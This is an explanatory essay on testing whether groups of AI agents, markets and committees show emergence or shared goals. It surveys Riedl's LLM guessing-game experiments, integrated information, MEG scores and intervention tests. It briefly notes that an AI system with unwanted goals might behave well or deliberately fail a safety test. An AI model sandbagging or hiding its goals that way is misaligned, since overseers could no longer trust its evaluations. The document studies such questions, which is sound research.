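Riedl's agents played a game that requires coordination but makes it difficult. Each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They cannot communicate or see one another's guesses, and they do not know how many players there are. If the target is 134, ten agents who reason alike will all guess the same number, so their sum will swing between 130 and 140. They could hit 134 if four guessed 14 and six guessed 13, but they have no way to agree on who guesses which.

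Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent an invented character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Riedl defined the group's overall state as the amount by which its sum missed the target, and a member's state as the distance of its guess from an equal share of the target.

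Riedl compared each group's score with scores from shuffled copies of the same game. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within a round, which preserves the sum but erases who guessed what. Another cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and reorders them, which destroys longer patterns. The second shuffle also breaks up patterns in a single agent's guesses, so a group whose agents merely drift could still score higher than the shuffled copies. To guard against this, he removed steady trends from the data and, in a separate check, compared the groups with simulated agents that halve the range mechanically.

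Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups, tested individually, scored significantly above their shuffled copies at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance. When Riedl pooled the evidence across groups, the result was highly significant under every prompt. The typical score after correction was also above zero under each prompt, though the evidence was weaker for the third (p = 0.02). The test therefore provides some evidence about groups of this kind in general, but an investigator could hardly use it to determine whether a particular group forms a system.

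Riedl's second test looks for synergy between pairs of agents, measured by how well their present guesses jointly predict their next ones. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* explains the idea behind the test, that a system can have emergent features only if there is synergy between its present and future states. Individually, 37 per cent of groups passed with the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personas and 18 per cent with the third prompt. But under both definitions of redundancy that Riedl used, the two unconnected agents in different cities would have a full bit of synergy, so the result depends heavily on the comparison used.

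The choice of comparison changes the result. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and removed steady trends, the plain and persona groups passed clearly and the third-prompt groups did not (p = 0.99). Against the simulated range-halvers, only the third-prompt groups passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers this comparison stricter because it excludes whatever agents would do by following the feedback independently. He may be right, but the finding is fragile because it reverses with the baseline.

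A third test gives clearer support for his view that the prompt changed how the groups worked. Under the third prompt, the combined guesses of three agents carried significant information about the group's next error, while under the other two they carried about none. But the third agent added almost nothing to the most informative pair, which suggests that the agents were aligning with one another more than dividing the labour in a complicated way. They did settle into more distinct individual habits, and one justified starting in the middle by citing its persona's experience of "corraling cattle or wrangling numbers".

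Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, we can attribute such differences between conditions to the prompts. The prompts did not make GPT-4.1 groups significantly more successful. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, although the two in combination did. All the prompts also told every agent that its goal was to help the group reach the number, so the experiment examines how members with a known common goal coordinate and does not test for a goal that no member has.

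Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per prompt.

| Model | Groups that hit the target: plain, persona, third prompt | Whole-group score, evidence pooled across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | None (p = 1.00) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | Moderate (p = 0.015) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | None (p = 0.66) |
| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | Strong (p = 0.0002) |

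The pairwise test was significant for all four models when pooled. For Gemini, another version of the whole-group test, which checks whether the typical corrected score exceeds zero, gave strong positive results under both prompts with personas. Unusually, Qwen3's agents reasoned in circles when, say, 8 had been too low and 9 too high, because they did not realise that the other agents' guesses had changed in between. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. All these models are well behind those in use in late 2026, and newer ones might coordinate better or get stuck in different ways.

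*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, but it covers only the game and not the synergy measures. It compared four models with human groups of 2 to 17 players. When the feedback included the size of the error, the models tended to overcorrect, while people undercorrected. In the largest human groups, 19 per cent of players kept the same guess for an entire game with this feedback, which left fewer people to coordinate. No AI agent did so. When the feedback was only "too high" or "too low", small groups of some models were faster than people.

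Maini and colleagues also tried instructing agents in small groups to develop consistent roles and adapt to the group. The instructions had no systematic effect, and most models took longer. This result fits poorly with Riedl's claim that prompts can steer groups into complementary roles, but it does not refute the claim, because the groups, prompts and models differed. In a further experiment, they trained a model to keep its previous guess more often. Groups often did best when their agents kept their previous guesses some of the time but not always. Changing a simple habit of the individual agents, without changing what any of them was aiming at, was thus enough to change how well the group performed.

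### Integrated information in teams, Wikipedia and Internet traffic

Neuroscientists had already built a related measure, called integrated information or phi, to quantify consciousness in brains. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) illustrates it with two pairs of elements that do not interact with each other. Together the pairs generate four bits of information, but each generates two on its own, so combining them into one system adds none.

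*Integrated information as a metric for group interaction* (Engel and Malone, 2018) applies versions of phi to groups of people and computers. Calculating phi doesn't require choosing a V. The simplest version in the paper is the information that the group's complete state carries about its next complete state, minus the information each part carries about its own next state. The three pairs of agents show how this version differs from Riedl's score.

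| Pair | Riedl's score | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| Random digits that always match or always differ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| The same unchanging digit | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Unconnected agents, each with an unchanging digit | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Phi handles the unconnected pair correctly, because each agent's past fully explains its own future. It still penalises agreement.

In their first study, Engel and Malone used recordings of 68 groups of four people who had worked on tasks such as thinking up uses for a brick and solving puzzles from an intelligence test. Some groups talked face to face and others typed. They defined a group's state only by who was speaking or typing at each moment. Phi correlated with the groups' general performance across the tasks (r = 0.37), accounting for about 14 per cent of the variation.

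The second study covered the editing histories of 999 Wikipedia articles. Groups of editors whose articles reached higher quality ratings had higher phi in the weeks beforehand, even allowing for the number of editors and how often they edited. In the third study, Engel and Malone sampled one minute of traffic on an Internet backbone link about every six months from 2008 to 2014. They recorded which machines were sending data in each tenth of a second and found that phi rose over the six years.

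The Internet result needs the most caution. Up to 1.6 million machines sent data in a sampled minute, but the calculation became unstable at around 200 machines, so Engel and Malone analysed subsets of 100. The upward trend appeared with three ways of choosing connected machines but disappeared, as they had expected, when they chose machines at random. In 67 per cent of cases the first calculation gave an impossible value or none, so they dropped the least variable machines until it worked. They also adjusted for a drop in phi after a hardware change at the recording site.

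All three studies measure the timing of activity and ignore its content. A team that plans and a team that quarrels could have the same phi if their members took turns in the same pattern. Machines that follow common rules for sending and acknowledging data also affect one another's timing, even if they share no aim. Engel and Malone suggest reading phi as a measure of collaboration, and say that simpler measures might predict performance equally well. They had no measure of performance for the Internet.

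### Short records and the choice of overall state

Short records distort all these calculations. If two people each toss a coin ten times, their results will usually look at least slightly related by chance. Mutual information cannot fall below zero, so these chance patterns can only raise it, in this case by somewhat less than a tenth of a bit on average. Riedl's score for a group of ten adds one such error and subtracts ten, which can lower the score of an unconnected group by more than half a bit. His pairwise test errs upward, because even with guesses reduced to high and low, two agents' present and next guesses can combine in sixteen ways, many of which never occur in a short game.

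Riedl subtracts the median score of the shuffled copies to correct for this, and repeats the analysis with other estimation methods. But a game ends when the group hits the target, so the least successful groups have the longest records and the most time to develop patterns.

The investigator also has to decide what counts as a part, which overall state to follow and how far ahead to predict. In the fish market, the overall state V could be the average price of cod, the number of stalls that raised their prices or the amount of unsold fish, and each might give a different score. Engel and Malone chose a delay of two seconds for conversations because phi peaked there. That delay is plausible, but choosing it because it gives the highest phi makes the level of phi hard to interpret. Riedl's V, the distance from the target, is a better choice than most because it concerns what the agents were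 supposed to achieve. But any predictable error raises the score, whether the error shrinks or swings between too high and too low for the whole game.

Riedl and Rosas respond to such problems by asking researchers to report every choice, try at least one alternative and state what their shuffles preserve and destroy. More broadly, they claim that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if the parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. This criterion would make many loose claims about AI groups testable. Their paper does not independently confirm Riedl's experiments, because he is an author of both papers and the experiments are one of its three main examples. Riedl and Rosas also concede that exact decomposition becomes impractical with six or more sources, so researchers studying a group of ten have to use pairs, triplets or summary scores instead.

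Researchers can test a single AI model more thoroughly because it has a fixed list of components, produces long records on demand and can be run again with any part disabled. Companies and markets have none of these features, though a group of AI agents may have some. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied a similar decomposition to the components inside language models, measuring their activity at every word or word fragment. Riedl and Rosas report that, in this study, synergy was concentrated in the middle layers and absent in untrained models, and that switching off the synergistic components harmed complex tasks more than switching off redundant ones.

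### Integration without a goal

Riedl warns against treating synergy as evidence of sophisticated cognition. He describes it as a structural property of how parts relate to wholes, and it arises even in simple models of contagion. In a conference abstract also called *Reconciling emergences*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2020) illustrated the theory with recordings from macaque brains during a reaching task and with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. The theory covers both the monkey, which presumably has a goal, and the grid, which has none in any ordinary sense, so an investigator cannot use it alone to tell whether a system has goals.

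A high score also does not exclude rival explanations of the group's behaviour. The pair with random digits scores one bit whether a wire connects the agents or a hidden controller sends each unconnected agent its digit. The controller corresponds to a leader or designer whose goal is mistaken for the group's. Riedl and Rosas point out that, in general, synergy in a record of behaviour does not establish a matching mechanism, and correlations alone do not justify a causal reading. In this example, reversing one agent's digit could distinguish the two cases. The pair would keep to the new relation from then on if a wire connected them, but the old relation would return in the next round if a controller were still sending digits as before.

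## Inferring a group's goal from its behaviour

A pair of agents joined by a wire can score highly for integration without having a goal. To find out whether a group has one, an investigator can guess a goal, predict how a system with that goal would behave, and compare the prediction with the group's recorded behaviour. Researchers developed this method for individual people, animals and robots. An investigator can apply it to a group by treating the group as one agent, but this makes several of the method's known problems worse.

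### Working backwards from choices

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward for some outcomes and learns the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the behaviour as given and searches for the utility function that best explains it.

Suppose the hospital committee has chosen between rival sites thirty times. An investigator might guess that the committee's utility for a site depends on how much waiting time it saves and how close it is to the senior consultants' homes, with an unknown weight on each. A common assumption is that the committee usually, but not always, picks the site with the higher utility:

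probability of a site = exp(β × its utility) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all sites on offer

The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the committee picks the best site. When β is zero, the committee picks at random, and when β is large, it almost always picks the best site. A computer searches for the weights that make the thirty recorded choices most probable. If nearly all the weight falls on closeness to the consultants' homes, the method attributes that goal to the committee.

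This fails when the two features go together. If every site near the consultants' homes also cut waiting times, the record would fit either goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must see its whole environment, maximise its utility perfectly and do so equally well in new environments, and the experimenter must be free to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions, and a hospital committee presumably doesn't meet them either.

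Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the behaviour has a goal. Applied to a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, it would return a utility function that favours low places.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) added a rival explanation, that the system is a device rather than an agent. A system is a device if we describe it by which output follows which input, and an agent if we describe it by what it optimises. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, so physics describes it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because both descriptions are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, can be described mechanically as turning board positions into moves, but that description takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants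 to win at go" is short.

To compare the two descriptions, Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule. They take many possible agents and average the probability that each gives to the recorded actions. They do the same for many possible devices. Starting from even odds, the result is:

probability of an agent = agent average ÷ (agent average + device average)

In principle, shorter descriptions count for more in the averages, and each extra bit of length halves a description's weight.

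The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was in front of it. An agent took the shortest route to one of the balloons, making mistakes at some rate. The odds below are calculated from the reported probabilities.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
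| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle's clumsy journey is better evidence of a goal than its direct one because, as Orseau and colleagues explain, the balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description fitted this run better when they assumed a single fixed goal, but the agent description fitted much better when they allowed occasional changes of goal. A committee's behaviour might show a similar change of goal when a new majority takes over.

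The method classified the random triangle as a device only because it has to choose between two descriptions, neither of which fits the triangle well. The result also depends on which goals and devices are listed as candidates. Someone watching the triangle follow a wall might think that it wanted to stay near the wall, but Orseau and colleagues listed only the four balloons as possible goals. For a group, I would choose the candidate devices especially carefully. A description of an ant colony as having a goal should have to predict the ants' trails better than the description "each ant follows the strongest scent", which contains no goal of the colony but may predict the trails just as well.

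### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score for how well a particular goal predicts behaviour. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Entropy here is a measure of randomness. For each level of success at the goal, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. They then pick the level at which this model best predicts what the system did. For one decision, the model is the formula with β above, and the score is:

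MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln(probability the model gives to the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of possible actions)]

If there are several decisions, one adds up their terms. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model has β = ln 2, which predicts the same 80 per cent. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

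MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero if it acts at random, or if the candidate goal concerns something it cannot affect. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. A system that reliably does the worst thing for a goal scores as highly as one that reliably does the best, so the investigator also has to check whether the system is working towards the goal or against it.

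Another of their theorems shows why it is hard to tell means from ends. If the fish sellers' decisions affect their profits only through prices and sales, the sellers will score at least as high for some goal about prices and sales as for any goal about profits. A high score for the goal of keeping cod expensive therefore cannot show whether the sellers want high prices for their own sake or for the sake of profit.

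When there are many decisions in a row, a computer can find the score as follows:

1. Start with any value of β.
2. Work backwards from the last decision. Value each action by its immediate utility plus a softened maximum of the values available at the next step, (1/β) ln Σ exp(β × value), and use these values in the formula for the model's choices.
3. Compare the average utility that the system earns with what the model earns. Raise β if the system does better and lower it if the system does worse.
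4. Repeat until the two averages match, then calculate the score.

If the investigator has no particular goal in mind, the computer can adjust the utility function along with β. It may find a good utility function but miss the best one, so the result is a lower bound. Either way, the investigator has to be able to run the model's behaviour in the same environment, which is easy in a simulation but close to impossible in a real fish market.

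MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When they made a tenth of the agent's moves random, the MEG score for the real reward was 2.4. The score was 0.2 when half the moves were random and almost zero when more were.

In a second experiment, the agent made no mistakes. As the goal region grew from one square to four, the scores for the real reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Broadly, success became weaker evidence of a goal as the task got easier, although the score rose slightly at the last step. When the computer searched for a utility function instead of using the real reward, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. With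 a single goal square, the search averaged 34.3, below the 37.8 for the real reward, so it sometimes misses the best utility function.

The experiments suggest that MEG is very sensitive to mistakes that lose a lot of reward. The score for the real reward fell from 37.8 with no random moves to 2.4 when a tenth of the moves were random. This is probably because, under the model, a competent agent's mistakes mostly lose little reward, while a random step beside a cliff can lose a lot. A group that coordinates well but occasionally blunders could score low for a goal it really has.

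### Three agents and two sites

One can apply MEG to a group by treating the members' joint action as one decision, although MacDermott and colleagues did not do this. Suppose three AI agents each choose one of two sites for a backup in every round, so there are eight possible joint actions. The candidate goal is agreement, so the utility is 1 if all three choose the same site and 0 otherwise. The agents agree in 90 per cent of rounds, on each site equally often, and their disagreements are spread evenly over the other six joint actions.

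The most random behaviour with 90 per cent agreement gives a probability of 0.45 to each of the two ways of agreeing and 1/60 to each of the six ways of disagreeing. The score is therefore:

ln 8 + 0.9 ln 0.45 + 0.1 ln(1/60) = 2.08 − 0.72 − 0.41 = 0.95 nats

If the agents always agreed, they would score ln 4 = 1.39, the maximum for this goal. This maximum is below ln 8 because the goal doesn't specify which site they agree on. Each agent chooses each site half the time, so an investigator who studied the agents one by one would score each agent's preference for a site at 0.

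The table gives the scores for some other records.

| Behaviour of the three agents | Agreement as a goal of the group | Each agent's own site preference, added up |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |
| They agree 90% of the time, on each site equally often | 0.95 | 0 |
| They always agree, on each site equally often | 1.39 | 0 |
| They all choose the first site every time | 1.39 | 2.08 |
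| They never agree, and all six patterns are equally common | 0.29 | 0 |

If all three agents choose the first site every time, the goal of agreement gets its maximum score, even though each agent may just like that site. Separate preferences explain this record better than a goal of agreement does, so one should calculate both columns. The agents that never agree get a positive score because they fail to agree more often than they would by chance.

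A score of 0.95 nats is still weak evidence of a goal. In this example, it equals the information that the agents' choices share, about 1.4 bits, so it shows only that the choices depend on one another or on something else. An outside signal could produce the same score. Suppose a light shows red or green equally often, and each agent ignores the others and follows the light 96.5 per cent of the time when picking a site. The agents will agree in 90 per cent of rounds, and each of the eight joint actions will be exactly as common as before. No analysis of the choices alone could distinguish these agents from ones that try to agree.

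A record of the light would help. The hypothesis that each agent follows the light scores 0.54 nats per agent, or 1.63 in total, well above the 0.95 for agreement. If the investigator doesn't know about the light, the only remedy is to interfere with the agents or their surroundings and see whether they still agree.

### What gets harder in larger groups

The number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents choosing between two sites have 1,024, and the ten agents in Riedl's guessing game, who each named a number from 0 to 50, had more than 100 million billion. The growth doesn't matter much if the investigator has already specified the goal, because the score for agreement depends only on how often the agents agree.

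Searching for an unknown goal is much riskier than testing one named in advance. Suppose ten agents each toss a coin in each of twenty rounds, and no pattern of results repeats. An investigator can always invent a utility function that gives 1 to the twenty patterns that occurred and 0 to the rest. It will score ln(1,024/20), or 3.9 nats, even though the behaviour is pure chance. Testing the invented goal on further rounds exposes the mistake, because the favoured patterns will turn up only about 2 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues warn of a related problem. If the utility function can be chosen freely enough, every system that acts predictably gets the highest possible score for a goal about its own actions. Agreement is close to such a goal, so the investigator should name it before looking at the record.

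Partial observation is a problem even with one agent, because its choices depend on what it believes as well as what it wants. Arghal and colleagues cite Bellot and others (2025), who found that any gap between an agent's picture of the world and the world itself strictly limits what an observer can infer about the agent's goals. In a group, each member may also know something different. One of the three agents may know that a site is full and have no way to tell the others. An observer who treats their joint action as one decision assumes that the group knows everything any member knows, so a group that only fails to pass on information will look less interested in its goal than it is.

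Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, suggest a different test for systems that observe only part of their surroundings (a POMDP is a decision problem of this kind). The investigator looks for a way to read the system's internal states as beliefs, then checks whether those beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires and whether the actions are the best ones given those beliefs. The test allows the beliefs to be false, but it requires the investigator to know how the system works inside, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. That assumption might be realistic for AI agents that keep a shared log, but hardly for a market.

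The members may also try to predict one another. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they move at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual way of calculating probabilities from it no longer works. If the mice compete and one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

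We may be able to avoid the loop by giving each decision a time and letting each mouse react to what the other did a moment earlier. Each mouse would still have to reason about the other's reasoning. To test whether the group has a particular goal, we can avoid the whole problem by treating the joint action as one decision. But to test the rival explanation that the members have separate goals, we have to model them separately, and the problem returns. This comparison matters most in cases like the fish market, where separate goals are the hardest alternative to rule out.

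### Too many goals fit the same behaviour

Even a complete record of one agent's behaviour does not single out a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that if a system always responds in the same way to the same history, some combination of goal and beliefs makes its behaviour uniquely optimal. It is enough to suppose that the system believes any other behaviour would make success impossible. By this reasoning, the hospital committee's goal may be to make precisely the decisions in its minutes, and the circling triangle is a perfect agent. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), uses this argument against Orseau and colleagues and questions whether behaviour can separate agents from other systems even in principle.

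I think the theorem rules out any test that relies on fit alone, but not one that also favours short descriptions. Stating the committee's supposed goal takes as long as copying out the minutes, so it has no advantage over a device description. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such attributions are rarely useful, and say that their framework cannot rank them from better to worse. But a test that favours simplicity depends on what the investigator counts as simple, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

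Some of the competing goals are also simple. Suppose each of the three backup agents just wants to share a site with other agents, and let the utility function count the pairs of agents at the same site. There are three pairs if all three agree and one otherwise. This function ranks the joint actions exactly as the goal of agreement does, so MEG gives both the same score on any record. With a fourth agent, the two goals would rank some joint actions differently. Splits of three to one and two to two are equally good under the goal of agreement, but agents that want to share a site should prefer three to one, which has three pairs instead of two.

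Rajcic and Søgaard add that we can always specify a goal more precisely. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. We can add another condition to any description of a goal, such as being able to eat the cheese immediately, and ask whether the mouse's goal includes it. Similarly, the three agents may want to agree, to agree before a deadline, or to agree only on sites with enough space.

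A finite record of a group's behaviour cannot rule out every more detailed version of its goal, but investigators seldom need it to. The customer who suspects the fish sellers needs to know whether they would act against a cheap new stall, not whether their goal includes a condition about Tuesdays.

### Confusing ability with aim

A system may fail to reach an outcome because it isn't pursuing that outcome or because it can't reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate this with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at getting cheese there, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is searching for it. They conclude that the behavioural definition is too permissive, because under it, any agent counts as directed towards any outcome it can't influence.

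This overlooks the formula, which gives the mouse a score of zero. MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is zero for anything a system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, so all behaviours are still equally directed towards cheese. Their objection is more useful as a warning about how to interpret a zero, since a mouse with no interest in cheese gets the same score as a hungry one that never had a chance to find any. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures evidence, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

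Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with the problem by measuring ability first, and Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this could in theory help with such cases. Everitt, who also worked on MEG, now defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

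In one task, a language model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, and record its errors. They then simulate the towers it would build if it chose blocks with errors of that size. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17 and the model's actual ones 16. The model then scores (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as the simulated ones.

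Most of the eight Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in March and April 2025, all now well behind the best, did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling one of the models to "really go for it" helped only a little. No model performed perfectly when asked to plan and build two towers of similar height, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to full goal-directedness on that task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score measures something stable.

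The method assumes that small tasks need less motivation than large ones, and that the model understands how the small tasks fit together. It also measures only whether a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model trained to finish quickly may skip measurements because it is pursuing speed instead.

Mistakes can help reveal a goal. Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grids to a goal square. It did worse in larger and more cluttered grids, as one would expect if it lacked ability. But when they put a key in a grid with no door to unlock, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Some of those moves would have gone that way by chance. But in another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. If the model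 had only been bad at navigation, its errors should not have favoured the key. An observer might infer that collecting keys was also one of its goals, or that it was used to puzzles in which keys matter.

To use Everitt's method on a group, an investigator would have to measure the ability of the whole group, because members who are capable individually may be unable to work together. Riedl's agents could not communicate, so the investigator should not compare their guesses with what ten agents could achieve by dividing up the total. For the three backup agents, a fairer standard would be how often they agreed in a separate exercise where their only task was to choose the same site, with the same means of communication as in their ordinary work. If they agreed 99 per cent of the time in that exercise, their 90 per cent agreement in ordinary work would suggest that they were also pursuing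 something else.

Groups can also hide their goals. Sellers who suspect that a customer is recording their prices can vary those prices enough to look like separate businesses. Arghal and colleagues likewise say that an AI system with unwanted goals might behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, whenever that served those goals.

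## Testing a supposed goal by intervention

An experiment can show whether the three AI agents that usually choose the same backup site are trying to agree or are each following the same coloured light. Suppose someone shows one agent the colours reversed. If the agents only follow the light, this agent will usually pick the other site, and all three will agree in about 3 per cent of rounds for as long as the reversal lasts. If they want to agree and were using the light as a signal, agreement will also collapse at first, but they should soon find another way to agree if they can see where the others' backups went.

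### Changing which action works

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea by defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any plug, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use the rock example to criticise Orseau's test, which considers only what a system actually does and so might class the rock as an agent.

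Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30.

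If an experimenter changes the probability of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that wants cheese should switch to choosing left. It should also switch if the probability stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four. The second change is the better test, because a mouse that merely walks towards the smell would switch after the first change but not the second.

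The test works only if the mouse can find out about the change. A mouse that has run right a thousand times will run right again the first time someone moves the cheese, even if cheese is its goal. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that a system can take into account when it settles on its behaviour from changes made afterwards without its knowledge. Only the first kind can be used to test for agency. In practice, the experimenter keeps the new arrangement in place over many trials until the behaviour settles.

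Intervention can also separate means from ends, which MacDermott's goal-directedness score could not do for the fish sellers. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means. The council could run a similar test in the fish market by guaranteeing every stall the same profit whatever it charges. Sellers who kept cod expensive for profit would then have no reason to resist a new stall that sold it cheaply. If they resisted anyway, they would seem to want high prices for some other reason.

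### From one agent to a group

An investigator can turn the definition into a test for a group as follows.

1. Name the outcome and the joint behaviour that brings it about now.
2. Change the surroundings so that this behaviour stops working and some other behaviour, also within the group's power, starts to work.
3. Give the group a way to discover the change, and time to respond.
4. Check whether the group moves to the new behaviour. Then make the outcome independent of anything the group does, and check that it stops adjusting.

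The last check excludes systems that respond to the change for an unrelated reason. If the sellers reorganise their stalls whenever the council changes any rule, their response to a particular rule is weak evidence that their goal concerns the price of cod.

A group whose members have only separate goals can also pass all four steps. To check for this, the investigator could offer one seller a large order at a discount that the others will never hear about and see whether the seller refuses.

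A related problem is deciding where one agent ends and the next begins. Suppose a company has two branches whose decisions never bear on each other. Kenton and colleagues see no way for an experiment to show whether one agent made both sets of decisions or two agents made one set each. They assume that separable decisions belong to separate agents.

Some systems adapt only through the process that created them. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way, since training fits a system's behaviour to its environment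 but the behaviour is fixed afterwards. Agents built on language models seem less clear-cut, since they can respond to text they receive during a task without further training.

A group can adapt even if none of its members does, because its membership can change. For example, if a hospital's managers replace committee members until waiting times fall, the committee may come to respond to new conditions although nobody on it changes their mind. To see this, the investigator would have to count the managers' appointments as part of the system and watch for months.

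Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding agents in a causal diagram. For every pair of variables, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, changes one and sees whether the other responds. They prove that the algorithm finds the right decisions and goals, but only if every agent behaves optimally in every situation and the experimenter can impose any relationship between a variable and its causes, which nobody could do in a fish market. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, call the algorithm theoretical.

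They also object that the algorithm treats some variables as "mechanisms", meaning the rules by which other variables behave, without defining what makes something a mechanism. The algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example if the example is drawn with such variables, but not if it is drawn without them. This matters for groups because people can easily disagree about whether a group has changed its rule or applied the same rule to new circumstances.

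### Replacing a group with one agent in a model

Kenton's definition applies to a single system, so applying it to a group requires justifying why many agents can be treated as one. Jørgensen and colleagues do this with causal games and causal abstraction.

A causal model consists of variables and rules for how each depends on others. Intervening means replacing one of these rules, for instance by fixing the price of ice instead of letting it depend on the weather. A causal game adds decision-makers to the model. In a causal game of the fish market, each stall's asking price is a decision, the weather is random, and the model includes which outcomes each seller values.

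Causal abstraction means replacing a detailed model with a simpler one that gives the same results, even after interventions. The detailed model might contain a dozen asking prices and the simple one only their average. To check the simple model, we tax ice in the detailed model, work out the new prices and average them. We then make the corresponding change in the simple model and compare the results. They have to match for every intervention the simple model is meant to cover. The average is not enough if a one-euro rise in it has different effects depending on which stall raised its price.

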